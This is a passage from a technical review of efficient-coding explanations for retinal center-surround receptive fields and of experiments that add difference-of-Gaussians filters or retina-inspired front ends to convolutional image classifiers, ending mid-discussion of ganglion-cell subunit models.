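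The bright row can be described as a broad curve that covers all but the highest frequencies, minus a narrower curve that covers only the low ones. As in the difference-of-Gaussians model, the broad curve corresponds to a narrow receptive field center in the image, and the narrow curve to a broad surround of opposite sign. In the dimmest row, the dip at low frequencies is almost gone, which leaves a filter that mostly blurs. Its center is also more than twice as wide as in bright light, because the gain drops to half its peak at about 7 cycles per degree instead of 18.

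The surround hasn't quite disappeared even then. The formula gives zero gain at f = 0 at every light level, because a 1/f² spectrum assigns infinite power to uniform light. But the surround becomes so wide and faint that an experiment with a normal-sized stimulus would miss it. Real scenes have finite power at f = 0, so the exact balance between center and surround comes from the idealized spectrum. The unbalanced cells of cats and macaques are therefore not evidence against the derivation.

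### Does the surround weaken in dim light?

As the theory predicts, Enroth-Cugell and Robson's cat cells lost their surrounds in dim light. *Dopamine-Mediated Circadian and Light/Dark-Adaptive Modulation of Chemical and Electrical Synapses* describes other cat studies in which surrounds were strongest in bright light and minimal after about 30 minutes in the dark. However, *Layers of inhibitory networks shape receptive field properties of AII amacrine cells* lists several studies that found weak or absent surrounds in the dark and others that found opposing surrounds in dim light.

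Atick compared his formula with measurements of how well people see faint gratings at different light levels, and found reasonable agreement. He calls this a parameter-free prediction, although he had to set several constants. None of them changed with the light level, so the shift from band-pass to low-pass wasn't fitted separately at each level. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), Atick and Redlich use the same theory to predict that contrast sensitivity should hardly depend on the light level at low frequencies and should grow with the square root of the light level at high ones. Both patterns were already known from experiments on people.

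These measurements, however, come from whole observers rather than single cells. Atick warns that the theory applies to the combined output of all the cells, and that it appears to predict the behavior of each one only because it assumes the cells are identical. In single-cell recordings, the best frequency shifts less with light level than it does in people.

In a newer test of the theory, *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023) used the difference between the dim ground and bright sky that a mouse sees. They calculated that ganglion cells that receive light from the sky should have stronger surrounds and smaller centers, and that cells that receive light from the horizon should have surrounds that are stronger in the upper half. They then mapped 31,135 receptive fields in 11 mouse retinas and found all three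 patterns. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the predictions were specific and nobody had expected most ganglion cell types to vary this way across the retina.

Evidence about what the surround achieves supports the theory less well. *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells* (Pitkow and Meister, 2012) confirmed that ganglion cells' spike trains are less correlated than the image. But nonlinear processing, including a steep threshold for firing, caused most of this reduction, and the receptive fields contributed less. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* reports that shifts of gaze add redundancy by making many ganglion cells in marmosets and mice fire together. So even in the retina, where the theory predicts the shape fairly well, whitening may not be the surround's main contribution.

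### Why round, and why on and off?

The derivation sets the gain at each frequency but not the phase, which determines where each frequency's light and dark stripes fall. If all the frequencies peak at the same point, the receptive field has a round center with a surround. Shifting each frequency by a quarter of a cycle leaves the gains unchanged but produces a lopsided, edge-like field. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, therefore point out that the benefits of band-pass filtering can't by themselves explain round receptive fields.

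Their own model has fewer assumptions about the filters and does not require round filters or two kinds of cell. It contains 100 units that look at 16×16-pixel patches of outdoor photographs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the noisy pixels and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the model then adds more noise. An algorithm adjusted all the weights and nonlinear functions to maximize the information in the outputs about the image, minus a penalty for each spike.

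With realistic amounts of noise, the filters became center-surround and split into 41 on-center and 59 off-center units. Each group covered the whole patch. The off-center filters were smaller, as they are in the primate retina. The nonlinear functions became rectifiers, so the model needed both kinds of unit to transmit the whole signal. The split also reduces the number of spikes, because an on unit stays silent while its off counterpart fires.

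When Karklin and Simoncelli reduced both kinds of noise to almost nothing, the same algorithm and photographs produced oriented filters, like those of cells in the visual cortex. They don't treat this as a prediction for the cortex, which receives signals that earlier stages have already transformed. But the result shows that optimizing for efficiency on natural images isn't enough to produce a center-surround shape, and that the amount of noise can determine whether the filters are round or oriented. With the low-noise filters, units operating under noisy conditions needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same information.

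### Several cell types from natural movies

Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018) used a different objective in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*. Their model retina had to let a decoder reconstruct natural movies as accurately as possible while keeping the total firing rate low. The best filters again whitened low frequencies and ignored very high ones. Transmitting the strong low frequencies in full would take a lot of firing, so the filters weakened them, and the very high frequencies are too weak to add much accuracy.

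In movies, most of the power is in coarse patterns that change quickly and fine patterns that change slowly. Covering these with two specialized cell types instead of one general type reduced the total firing rate by 33% at a fixed reconstruction error of 0.5%. One type had small, slow and numerous receptive fields, like midget cells, and the other had large, fast and sparse ones, like parasol cells. With one fitted constant, the model also matched how the proportion of midget cells changes across the human retina.

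Ocko and colleagues then trained a version with rectifiers and four cell types, and got on and off versions of both the midget-like and the parasol-like type. However, they had chosen the number of types beforehand, and had paired them into groups of equal size because they expected on and off types to emerge. They also couldn't find a good match with the mouse retina.

In *Efficient coding, channel capacity, and the emergence of retinal mosaics*, Jun, Field and Pearson (2022) did not set the number of cell types in advance. They gave each of up to 200 model cells its own filter and maximized information under a limit on firing. The optimized cells formed distinct types, each with its own mosaic, a regular arrangement of receptive fields that covers the image. As the number of available cells grew, the existing mosaics became denser until adding a cell to them provided less information than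 starting a new type. A new type then appeared, usually with faster responses and larger receptive fields.

Jun and colleagues restricted the spatial filters in most runs to differences of Gaussians for speed, so these runs aren't evidence for that shape. In preliminary runs without the restriction, the filters still became center-surround. The training movies also affected the results, since training only on the slowest ones produced cells that merely smoothed the input over time.

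The model also predicts how on and off mosaics fit together. On and off fields should sit on top of each other when the noise in the cells' output is low, and each off field should sit between on fields when that noise is high. The switch is abrupt, and it happens at a higher level of output noise when the input is noisier. Physiologists have found off fields sitting between on fields in recordings, which is a more detailed success for the model than predicting a round field with a surround.

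The theory is still far from explaining the whole retina. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, note that mice have at least 32 types of ganglion cell and macaques between 23 and 32, and that researchers have struggled to explain this variety with efficient coding. They suspect that the nearly linear models used in most of this work make different types look alike. More realistic models have more parameters, though, so they may have several equally good solutions, possibly none of which is the one found in the retina.

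### What the shape reveals about the objective

These models reach a similar shape by optimizing different things:

| Work | What the cells should achieve | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | transmit only what neighbors can't predict | noise added later |
| Atick | make outputs independent | noise in the input and added later |
| Karklin and Simoncelli | maximize information about the image | noise and the cost of spikes |
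| Ocko and colleagues | allow accurate reconstruction | noise and the cost of firing |

A center-surround field therefore can't show which of these objectives, if any, a system is optimized for. The four objectives overlap, since all assume correlated images and noise, and all provide some reason to avoid transmitting large, predictable signals. The shape is at most weak evidence for these shared features, because classification through a narrow layer and the requirements of scale-space theory also lead to center-surround filters, without a penalty on firing.

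Requiring a design to be close to optimal may not rule out many alternatives either. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) examines how photoreceptors should be arranged to capture the most information per cell. Regular arrays are only slightly better than random ones at every noise level, so very many arrangements are nearly as good as the best. The choice of filter seems to matter more, since mismatched filters needed 50% more spikes in Karklin and Simoncelli's model.

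Changes in a receptive field's shape distinguish between explanations better than the shape itself does. Efficient coding gives a reason for the surround to weaken in dim light, where the input is noisier, but scale-space theory doesn't, because its requirements don't involve noise. The equivalent experiment for an artificial network would be to vary the noise or the input statistics during training and measure how the kernels change.

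### Does the derivation apply to a classifier's deep layers?

Virgili and Marre list four things that any theory of this kind has to specify: the objective, the constraints, the statistics of the input and the form of the encoder. For a deep depthwise layer in ConvNeXt, they compare with the retina like this:

| | Retina, in the theory | Deep depthwise layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | preserve information about the image | help to classify it |
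| Constraints | noise, firing costs, limited number of cells | no explicit noise or energy cost |
| Input | natural images | channels computed by earlier layers |
| Encoder | one filter from image to output | one kernel among many processing steps |

None of the four matches directly, but there is a reasonable case that the derivation still applies. Its input must be spatially correlated but need not be a photograph. Channels in deep layers may well be correlated, because earlier layers combine overlapping parts of the image and objects extend over many positions. A 1/f spectrum also keeps its form when the image shrinks, so a channel that represents something like coarse brightness would have similar statistics at any depth.

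Some parts of training could also stand in for the missing constraints. ConvNeXt's normalization step fixes the spread of the channels at each position, so a channel with a large, predictable signal leaves less of that range for the others. Subtracting the predictable part would leave them more. Networks also tend to learn faster when their inputs have similar variances, which could favor kernels that whiten. Randomness in the usual training procedure, such as skipping whole blocks, might act like noise.

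The case against expecting a surround from these stand-ins is stronger at present. They only loosely resemble the constraints in the theory, and nobody appears to have shown that they produce a surround. Random skipping removes a block's entire contribution, whereas the derivation relies on independent noise at each position to make averaging over neighbors useful. In Karklin and Simoncelli's model, nearly noiseless units developed oriented receptive fields rather than round ones. In the networks of Lindsey and colleagues, receptive fields stayed oriented even with noise and a penalty on activity, unless there was also a bottleneck.

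The theory also assumes that the goal is to preserve the image, whereas a classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it tell the classes apart. Each ConvNeXt block adds its input to its output, so a depthwise kernel doesn't have to fit everything worth keeping into its own channel. The limited capacity that motivates whitening may therefore not apply to the kernel.

The kernels offer mixed evidence on whether image statistics are enough to produce these patterns. Babaiee and colleagues found no clear patterns in networks trained on CIFAR-10, although small photographs should also have roughly 1/f spectra. If image statistics were sufficient, the patterns should have appeared there, unless the small images or the training settings hid them. Kernels from ConvNeXt's first three layers worked equally well when reused throughout the network, so kernels evidently don't need to closely match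 each layer's statistics. The statistics may be similar in every layer, or the rest of the network may be able to adapt to almost any sensible kernel.

It would also be too easy to fit the theory to the kernels afterward. Most kernels in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny matched a plain Gaussian better than the filter with a surround. Efficient coding could explain this if those channels are noisy, like a retina in dim light, and the others are clean. Testing that explanation requires separate measurements of the signal and noise in each channel, but the kernel studies examined weights, not the signals the kernels receive. With those signals, researchers could use the formula above to predict a filter for each channel and check whether the kernels with the strongest surrounds are on the channels with the most correlated and least noisy inputs.

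## Networks that are given difference-of-Gaussians filters

Adding a difference of Gaussians (DoG) filter to a network by hand is a more direct way to test whether the filter is useful. Babaiee and colleagues did this about three years before they published any clusters of kernels. They later cited the result as a sign of a link between learned filters and mammalian vision, but a filter that helps when added by hand isn't necessarily one that training produces.

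### Separate pathways for on and off

*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) splits a few early layers of an ordinary classifier into two parallel pathways, each with half of the original filters. The network's input is convolved with a fixed on-center DoG and the matching off-center DoG, and each result is added to one of the pathways, which rejoin after these layers. The fixed kernels are 5×5, with a surround 1.5 times as wide as the center, and the network has no more trainable weights than the original classifier.

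They trained these networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 500 images each. The figures are averages over six runs:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 40.8% |
| Plain network with an extra connection that skips the early layers | 42.1% |
| Two pathways, trainable filters with random starting weights | 41.3% |
| Two pathways, fixed disc and ring with one weight each | 43.6% |
| Two pathways, fixed DoGs | 44.4% |
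| Two pathways, trainable filters that start as DoGs | 44.5% |

The fixed filters clearly help, and neither the extra connection nor the split into pathways fully explains the gain. A flat disc inside a flat ring provides 2.8 points of the 3.6-point gain, so having a center and an opposing surround seems to matter much more than the Gaussian profile. In a larger network, ResNet34, fixed DoGs raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.4%.

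Babaiee and colleagues also present a theorem that the two pathways learn "unique and complementary features". The proof shows that an on-center and an off-center filter respond differently to a spot of light, because one output is the negative of the other. It does not establish what the trainable layers in each pathway learn.

### Changed lighting, noise and inverted digits

For the robustness tests, Babaiee and colleagues used photographs of toys in five categories, taken under six kinds of lighting. They trained the networks on one kind of lighting and tested them on all six, then added noise to the test images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The comparison included dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off units during training, and a surround-modulation network, a 2019 design with a single fixed center-surround kernel after the first layer.

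| Test images | Plain network | With dropout | Surround modulation | On and off pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lighting | 88.4% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Average of five unfamiliar lightings | 70.6% | 72.5% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise (0.1) | 70.0% | 80.8% | 49.0% | 84.2% |
| Strong Gaussian noise (0.2) | 26.5% | 42.2% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| Strong salt-and-pepper noise (0.2) | 22.8% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 71.8% |

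The on and off pathways add 7.2 points under unfamiliar lighting and 4.9 under familiar lighting, so a large part of the improvement is better classification in general. The surround-modulation network uses only one kind of filter, but it does almost as well on average and better under one of the harder lighting conditions.

The noise results are much more dramatic, but the center-surround shape alone doesn't explain them. The surround-modulation network has that shape too, and moderate noise hurt it far more than it hurt the plain network. The two center-surround designs differ in their kernels and in where they place them, and either difference could be responsible. Babaiee and colleagues also didn't compare their filters with the obvious, simple remedy of adding noise to the training images.

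The effects were small in ResNet34. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 44.8% with the strongest Gaussian noise tested and from 25.5% to 26.0% on the darkest images, but fell from 31.8% to 31.7% on the images with the lowest contrast. Only the noise gain was larger than you would expect from a network that was already 1.7 points better on normal images.

In these toy and ResNet34 experiments, the fixed filters took their input from earlier layers, not the image. A balanced DoG applied to the image would cancel any uniform change in brightness, which is the usual explanation for why such filters help networks handle changes in lighting. When applied to a layer's output, it cancels only changes that are uniform in that output.

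Handwritten digits gave the most striking result. When Babaiee and colleagues swapped light and dark in the test images, the plain network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 29.0%, but the network with on and off filters only fell to 93.9%. Arithmetic explains most of this. If a balanced filter's output for an image is z, its output for the negative of that image is −z, so inverting the image merely exchanges the on and off outputs. For the digits, they apparently fed the network the sum of the two. The raw outputs would cancel to zero, so they presumably rectified each one first, and the sum is then

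max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

This is the same for an image and its negative, except perhaps at the borders, so the design made the network insensitive to inversion before any training.

### From kernel size to Gaussian width

Both this work and *Neural Echos* use a version of the DoG with a single amplitude A:

DoG(r) = (A/γ²)·exp(−r²/2γ²σ²) − A·exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here σ is the width of the surround, γσ is the width of the center, and γ, the ratio of center width to surround width, is less than 1. Both Gaussians have the same total weight, 2πAσ², so the filter's weights sum to zero.

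The remaining problem is to choose σ. The function crosses zero at the distance

r = 2γσ·√(−ln γ/(1 − γ²))

In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues set the center's radius to γ times half the kernel's width, so that r = γk/2 for a k×k kernel. Solving for σ gives

σ ≈ (k/4)·√((1 − γ²)/(−ln γ))

For a 7×7 kernel with γ = 0.5, the square root is √(0.75/0.693) = 1.04 and k/4 is 1.75, so σ is about 1.82 grid steps. The center's width is half that, 0.91 steps, and the weights change sign 1.75 steps from the middle.

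On the grid, about 10% of the surround falls outside the kernel. Babaiee and colleagues compensate by adjusting the two amplitudes until the positive and negative weights are equal in total, and then scale them to sum to 0.5 and −0.5. For this example, the weights come out as follows:

| Position | Weight |
|---|---|
| Middle | 0.155 |
| Beside the middle | 0.066 |
| Diagonal neighbor | 0.020 |
| Two steps along a row or column | −0.013 |
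| Three steps along a row or column | −0.014 |
| Corner | −0.004 |

The formula bases the surround on the kernel size rather than on physiological measurements. A ratio of γ = 0.5 makes the surround twice as wide as the center, which is proportionally narrower than in any of Enroth-Cugell and Robson's cat cells. The exact balance between center and surround doesn't match those cells either. An experiment with this filter therefore tests an engineering DoG, and a success would not show that the retina's proportions are good.

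### Starting the kernels as DoGs

Trained depthwise networks contain clusters of center-surround kernels, so Babaiee and colleagues tried using DoG kernels as the starting weights, which might reduce the training needed. They gave each depthwise kernel a random γ between 0 and 0.5, made it on-center or off-center with equal probability, and trained the network as usual. They compared this with Kaiming initialization, a standard method that draws every weight independently at random.

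| Network | Kernel size | Random start | DoG start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 7×7 | 76.17% | 76.74% | 0.57 |
| HorNet-tiny | 7×7 | 76.06% | 76.40% | 0.34 |
| ConvMixer-512 | 9×9 | 64.00% | 66.34% | 2.34 |

These are single accuracy figures on ImageNet, without error bars or any mention of repeated runs. The ConvMixer gain is large enough to take seriously, but the two small gains are hard to interpret. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-tiny and HorNet-tiny for 50 epochs, far fewer than the 300 they later used for their eight-filter networks. Repeated ImageNet runs of a similar network have varied by about 0.1 points after full training, which suggests that a half-point gain is probably real, but short runs may vary more.

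On CIFAR-10, starting from difference-of-Gaussians filters gave little or no improvement across several runs. The paper links this to the lack of clear patterns in kernels trained on CIFAR-10. That would make sense if starting from these filters helps only when training would have produced similar ones anyway.

Babaiee and colleagues then varied the recipe for the ConvMixer:

| Starting kernels | Accuracy |
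|---|---|
| Random | 64.00% |
| On-center only, γ between 0 and 0.5 | 64.78% |
| On-center and off-center, γ between 0 and 1 | 65.20% |
| On-center and off-center, γ between 0 and 0.5 | 66.34% |

Using only on-center kernels loses two-thirds of the gain. A shortage of either on-center or off-center kernels could plausibly hurt a ConvMixer, where a kernel's sign matters. It should make little difference in ConvNeXt, where the sign hardly matters, and this prediction would be easy to test.

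The benefit of smaller values of γ is less informative about the retina. Babaiee and colleagues chose the upper limit of 0.5 because the trained kernels they had looked at had small centers. The recipe therefore includes information from trained networks, so any success can't be attributed entirely to the retinal model.

When γ is below about 0.29, the center of a 7×7 kernel shrinks to a single grid point, so more than half of the kernels start with one large weight in the middle and faint weights of the opposite sign everywhere else. Such a kernel mostly copies its input and subtracts a local average. A signal can pass through many layers of near-copies without getting scrambled, which may be all the help a deep network needs early in training. Starting the same networks from small Gaussian bumps with no surround would show how much the surround contributes, but *Neural Echos* doesn't include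 that comparison.

### Smooth random kernels without a retina

Trockman and colleagues come close to running that control. In their first method, they calculated the covariance matrix of the kernel weights in each layer of a trained network. This matrix records how each pair of weights varies together. They then drew new random kernels with the same covariances and used them as starting weights for another network.

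The source network could be much smaller than the target. A ConvMixer with 256 channels did better with kernels drawn from the statistics of a 32-channel ConvMixer than from those of a 256-channel one. Covariances from shallower networks, and from ones with other patch sizes, also beat the usual starting weights in most cases.

This led Trockman and colleagues to their formula for smooth random kernels, which requires neither a trained network nor an opposing surround. They also made the kernels wider in deeper layers, because trained kernels are. In their setting for trainable ImageNet kernels, the width of the underlying Gaussian grows from about 0.4 grid steps in the first layer to about 0.95 in the last.

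The next table compares the two methods. All the networks use 7×7 or 9×9 kernels, and Trockman and colleagues trained theirs for 50 epochs.

| Network | Starting kernels | Usual start | Structured start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | DoG | 76.17% | 76.74% | 0.57 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | smooth random | 75.99% | 77.11% | 1.12 |
| ConvMixer-512 | DoG | 64.00% | 66.34% | 2.34 |
| ConvMixer-512, 12 layers | smooth random | 67.03% | 67.34% | 0.31 |
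| ConvMixer-512, 24 layers | smooth random | 67.76% | 69.52% | 1.76 |
| ConvMixer-512, 32 layers | smooth random | 65.00% | 68.84% | 3.84 |

ConvNeXt-tiny offers the fairest comparison because its two baselines are almost equal, and smooth random kernels gave about twice the gain of the DoG start there. The ConvMixer gains depend heavily on depth, and the DoG's gain of 2.34 points is well within their range. On CIFAR-10, where the DoG start did little or nothing, smooth random kernels gave gains of up to 1.6 points, with three runs per setting. Kernels that are not modelled on the retina can therefore help a network at least as much as DoG kernels.

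These results don't establish that smooth random kernels are better. The two teams used different training procedures, nobody has tested both methods under the same procedure, and both teams' ImageNet figures are single numbers. Smooth random kernels also lowered the accuracy of the small ConvNeXt-Atto from 70.0% to 68.1%, and the method worked poorly for 3×3 kernels.

Another of Trockman and colleagues' experiments bears on whether exact shapes matter at all. They trained a 12-layer ConvMixer on ImageNet for ten epochs from several kinds of starting kernel, either letting the kernels train or freezing them:

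| Starting kernels | Kernels trained | Kernels frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| Copied from a fully trained network | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Random, with covariances from that network | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Random, from the formula (better setting) | 55.5% | 52.4% |

When the kernels could train, starting from the finished shapes was no better than starting from random kernels with similar statistics. Exact shapes added one to two points only when the kernels were frozen. So even if trained kernels are DoGs, success with a DoG start is weak evidence for it, because results in this kind of experiment barely depend on the exact shape.

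The gain from smooth random kernels in ConvNeXt-tiny had almost vanished by 150 epochs. The benefit of starting with DoG filters may well fade in the same way, but *Neural Echos* doesn't report longer runs.

### Front ends modeled on the retina and the cortex

Other researchers have put fixed biological filters in front of a network, often as part of a larger model of early vision. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, found that banks of fixed filters made networks more tolerant of noise and less reliant on shortcuts such as texture. Accuracy on new kinds of test image rose by around 20–35%. But they credit Gabor filters in particular, which model the cortex, so the result does not specifically support using DoG filters.

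*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) describes similar work by Kang and colleagues, who hard-wired receptive fields into a network's first layer. After training on photographs, their network did well on sketches, but conventional networks did not. Freeman thinks it is a wasted opportunity that deep networks usually lack separate on and off pathways.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques built the most retina-like front end so far in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024). It combines fixed DoGs, whose sizes and sensitivities come from recordings, with steps that adjust for local brightness and contrast. They placed it in front of a ResNet18 and trained the network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images. Averaged over four runs, the network kept 99.3% of the standard ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy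 on corrupted images was 12.7% higher in relative terms. That relative gain was 10.3% with a model of the primary visual cortex (V1) instead, and 18.1% with both.

A year later, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, moved to full-sized ImageNet and ResNet50. Their block models the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which is part of the thalamus. It has three color channels for P cells and one colorless channel for M cells. Each channel goes through four steps:

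1. Subtract the image's average brightness and divide by it.
2. Apply a DoG.
3. Divide by a measure of local contrast.
4. Add noise like that of real neurons.

They tuned the block until its responses to gratings matched six average properties of recorded cells, including the sizes of center and surround. Its DoG is therefore much closer to a measured receptive field than the balanced one in *Neural Echos*. The block's output then passes through the V1 model's Gabor filters, nonlinear steps and additional noise before reaching the ResNet50.

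The robustness score is the average accuracy on three kinds of difficult image: those with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network (attacks), those with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and those in new styles such as cartoons and drawings. The PRIME method trains the network on randomly altered images.

| Network | Clean images | Attacks | Corruptions | New styles | Robustness score |
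|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 26.8 |
| With V1 model | 72.9% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 34.5 |
| With retina, thalamus and V1 | 70.4% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 36.1 |
| ResNet50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 36.5 |
| V1 model with PRIME | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 42.1 |
| All three models with PRIME | 72.0% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 42.7 |

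The complete front end raises the robustness score by 9.3 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 points. The V1 model alone provides most of that robustness gain. Adding the retina and thalamus raises robustness by another 1.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.5, which isn't obviously worthwhile. PRIME alone has a slightly higher robustness score than the complete front end and doesn't lower clean accuracy, but it protects much less against attacks.

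The benefits also vary with the type of image. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 39.6% on noisy images and from 20.9% to 33.9% on drawings, but it fell from 36.1% to 30.6% on images with simulated weather and from 23.3% to 22.7% on a dataset of sketches. Kang and colleagues' success with sketches may therefore not extend to other front ends.

To find out which parts matter, Piper and colleagues removed them one at a time. These scores are higher than those above because they leave out the stronger attacks:

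| Version | Clean images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 29.5 |
| V1 model only | 72.9% | 42.7 |
| Complete front end | 70.5% | 44.6 |
| Without P cells | 60.7% | 38.4 |
| Without M cells | 70.3% | 44.8 |
| Without contrast adjustment | 70.7% | 44.4 |
| Without noise in the retina and thalamus | 72.6% | 42.6 |
| Without V1 model | 71.6% | 44.3 |

The retina and thalamus block does nearly as well without the V1 model as with it, so it looks much more useful here than in the earlier comparison. But much of what the block adds to the V1 model seems to come from noise. Without its noise, the complete front end scores no better overall than the V1 model alone, doing slightly better on corruptions and slightly worse on attacks.

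None of these versions removes only the DoG. Removing the P cells comes closest, but that also removes all the color and most of the fine detail, so a large loss is unsurprising. Replacing each DoG with its center Gaussian would isolate the effect of the surround. Piper and colleagues mention that the DoG's low-pass filtering reduces high-frequency noise, which a plain blur would also do.

Their design also casts some doubt on the need for separate on and off pathways, because the front end made the network far more robust even with one signed channel in place of each on and off pair.

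### Why a useful addition says little about trained kernels

In the 2021 experiments, training didn't produce DoGs even though they improved accuracy. The two-pathway network reached 41.3% accuracy with trainable filters that started from random weights, against 44.4% with fixed DoGs. Babaiee and colleagues concluded that the network can't learn the center-surround structure on its own. When the trainable filters started as DoGs, all 64 kept the shape, but accuracy was nearly the same as with fixed DoGs. This shows that little in training pushed the filters away from the shape, which is a weaker finding than that training pushes filters toward it.

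The small dataset may be the cause, since training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images also failed to produce clear patterns. Even so, the result shows that gradient descent doesn't always find a filter that would be useful. It can also settle on filters for reasons unrelated to lighting or noise, such as how easily a signal passes through many layers early in training.

ResNet34's gain from an added DoG filter is also a reason to suspect that its own layers were not already filtering images as a retina does, because another such filter should then have been mostly redundant. This argument applies only loosely to ConvNeXt, because the networks given fixed DoGs here mainly use regular convolutions, whose kernels don't look center-surround. The depthwise networks received DoGs only as starting weights, and those experiments measured accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to changed lighting or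 noise.

Testing the claim about function requires changing kernels that a network has learned. Researchers could take a trained ConvNeXt, flatten the surrounds of its on-center and off-center kernels, and compare how much accuracy falls on normal, darkened and noisy images. If the surrounds do what the added filters did, accuracy should fall most on darkened and noisy images. If it fell equally on all three, the surrounds would matter to the network, but there would be no sign that they function as surrounds do in the retina.

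## Predicting recorded ganglion cells under natural images

A kernel that matches a difference of Gaussians (DoG) resembles a ganglion cell only as far as the DoG describes the cell. Most of the evidence for the DoG model comes from gratings, spots and edges, which are easy to control but look little like what an animal normally sees. Physiologists have since recorded ganglion cells' responses to natural images and measured how much of the response a linear receptive field can predict. That amount depends heavily on the type of cell, and one major reason the linear predictions fail is fairly well understood.

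### How to score a model

The usual starting point is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model. Fitting and testing one takes four steps:

1. Show the retina white noise, a checkerboard whose squares flicker at random. The average of the patterns that came just before each spike is an estimate of the cell's linear filter.
2. Apply the filter to the stimulus, which gives one number at each moment.
3. Find the curve that best converts this number into a firing rate. The curve is the nonlinear part of the model and can include a threshold, for example.
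4. Show a new stimulus many times, and compare the predicted firing rate with the average recorded one.

The repeats are necessary because a ganglion cell's response to the same stimulus varies randomly, and no model can predict that variation. Suppose the average firing rate at four successive moments is 0, 10, 30 and 0 spikes per second, and a model predicts 5, 10, 20 and 5. The squared errors add up to 150, and the squared deviations of the recorded rates from their mean of 10 add up to 600, so the model explains 1 − 150/600 = 75% of the variance. If the average of the odd-numbered repeats explains 90% of the variance in the even-numbered ones, the model explains 0.75/0.90 = 83% of the repeatable variance.

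Researchers usually exclude cells whose responses vary too much between repeats, so published scores describe the more reliable cells.

### One linear filter on natural scenes

Heitman (2016), in *Testing the generalizability of basic receptive field models of retinal function*, tested an LN model that also adjusts the firing rate after each spike, so it can reproduce the brief pause that follows. The test used recordings from 75 On and 181 Off parasol cells in three macaque retinas. The natural stimulus consisted of photographs that changed every second and, between changes, moved the way a macaque's eyes move during fixation.

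When fitted to white noise, the model predicted responses to new white noise well but largely failed on natural scenes. Heitman then fitted it to natural scenes, which improved its predictions for them, but they were still much less accurate than its predictions for noise. Adding adjustable nonlinear steps before and after the filter helped only slightly, and letting neighboring cells influence each other didn't change the conclusion.

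The filter had 169 free weights on a 13×13 grid, so it could take the shape of almost any DoG of a suitable size. A poor choice of widths therefore can't explain the failure. The failure might be partly due to all the weights sharing one time course, which rules out a surround that responds more slowly than the center. It might also be partly due to the size of the grid, which was only certain to cover two standard deviations of a Gaussian fitted to the receptive field. A typical surround extends much farther.

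### Two subunits and a grating

Another cause is that ganglion cells receive signals from bipolar cells rather than adding up light directly. Each bipolar cell covers only a small part of the ganglion cell's center. If a bipolar cell is excited by light, its output rises strongly when brightness increases but may barely change when brightness decreases, so the output is partly rectified. Physiologists call these small rectifying regions "subunits."

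Consider as an example an on-center cell whose center has two subunits, side by side, each with a weight of 0.5. The inputs in the table are brightness relative to a gray background. In the linear model, the cell adds the two inputs and then applies a threshold. In the second model, each subunit replaces negative inputs with zero before the cell adds them. In the third, negative inputs pass at half strength.

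| Stimulus | Left input | Right input | Linear | Full rectification | Partial rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform dark | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grating | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Grating, reversed | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bright patch with dark detail | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The linear filter predicts no response to the grating because the bright and dark halves cancel. With rectifying subunits, the dark half can't cancel the bright half, so the cell fires. It fires again when the grating reverses, much as Enroth-Cugell and Robson's Y cells did. All three models make the same prediction for uniform stimuli, so an experiment with large uniform patches would not reveal the subunits.

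In the DoG formula, the order in which the cell adds center and surround doesn't matter. But much of a real surround comes from horizontal cells, which act before the bipolar cells rectify their output. Suppose a bright surround subtracts 1 from each subunit's input. The grating then gives inputs of 0 and −2, and the fully rectifying model predicts no response. A dark surround adds 1 to each input, which gives 2 and 0 and a response of 1. In both cases, the linear model predicts the same response as the rectifying model. Their predictions for this grating differ only when the surround is neutral, so a cell's sensitivity to texture can depend on what surrounds it.

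The recordings in *Receptive field center-surround interactions mediate context-dependent spatial contrast encoding in the retina* are consistent with this account. The researchers showed natural movies to the receptive field's center, its surround, or both at once, and found that the two regions interact nonlinearly.

### Photographs and matching discs

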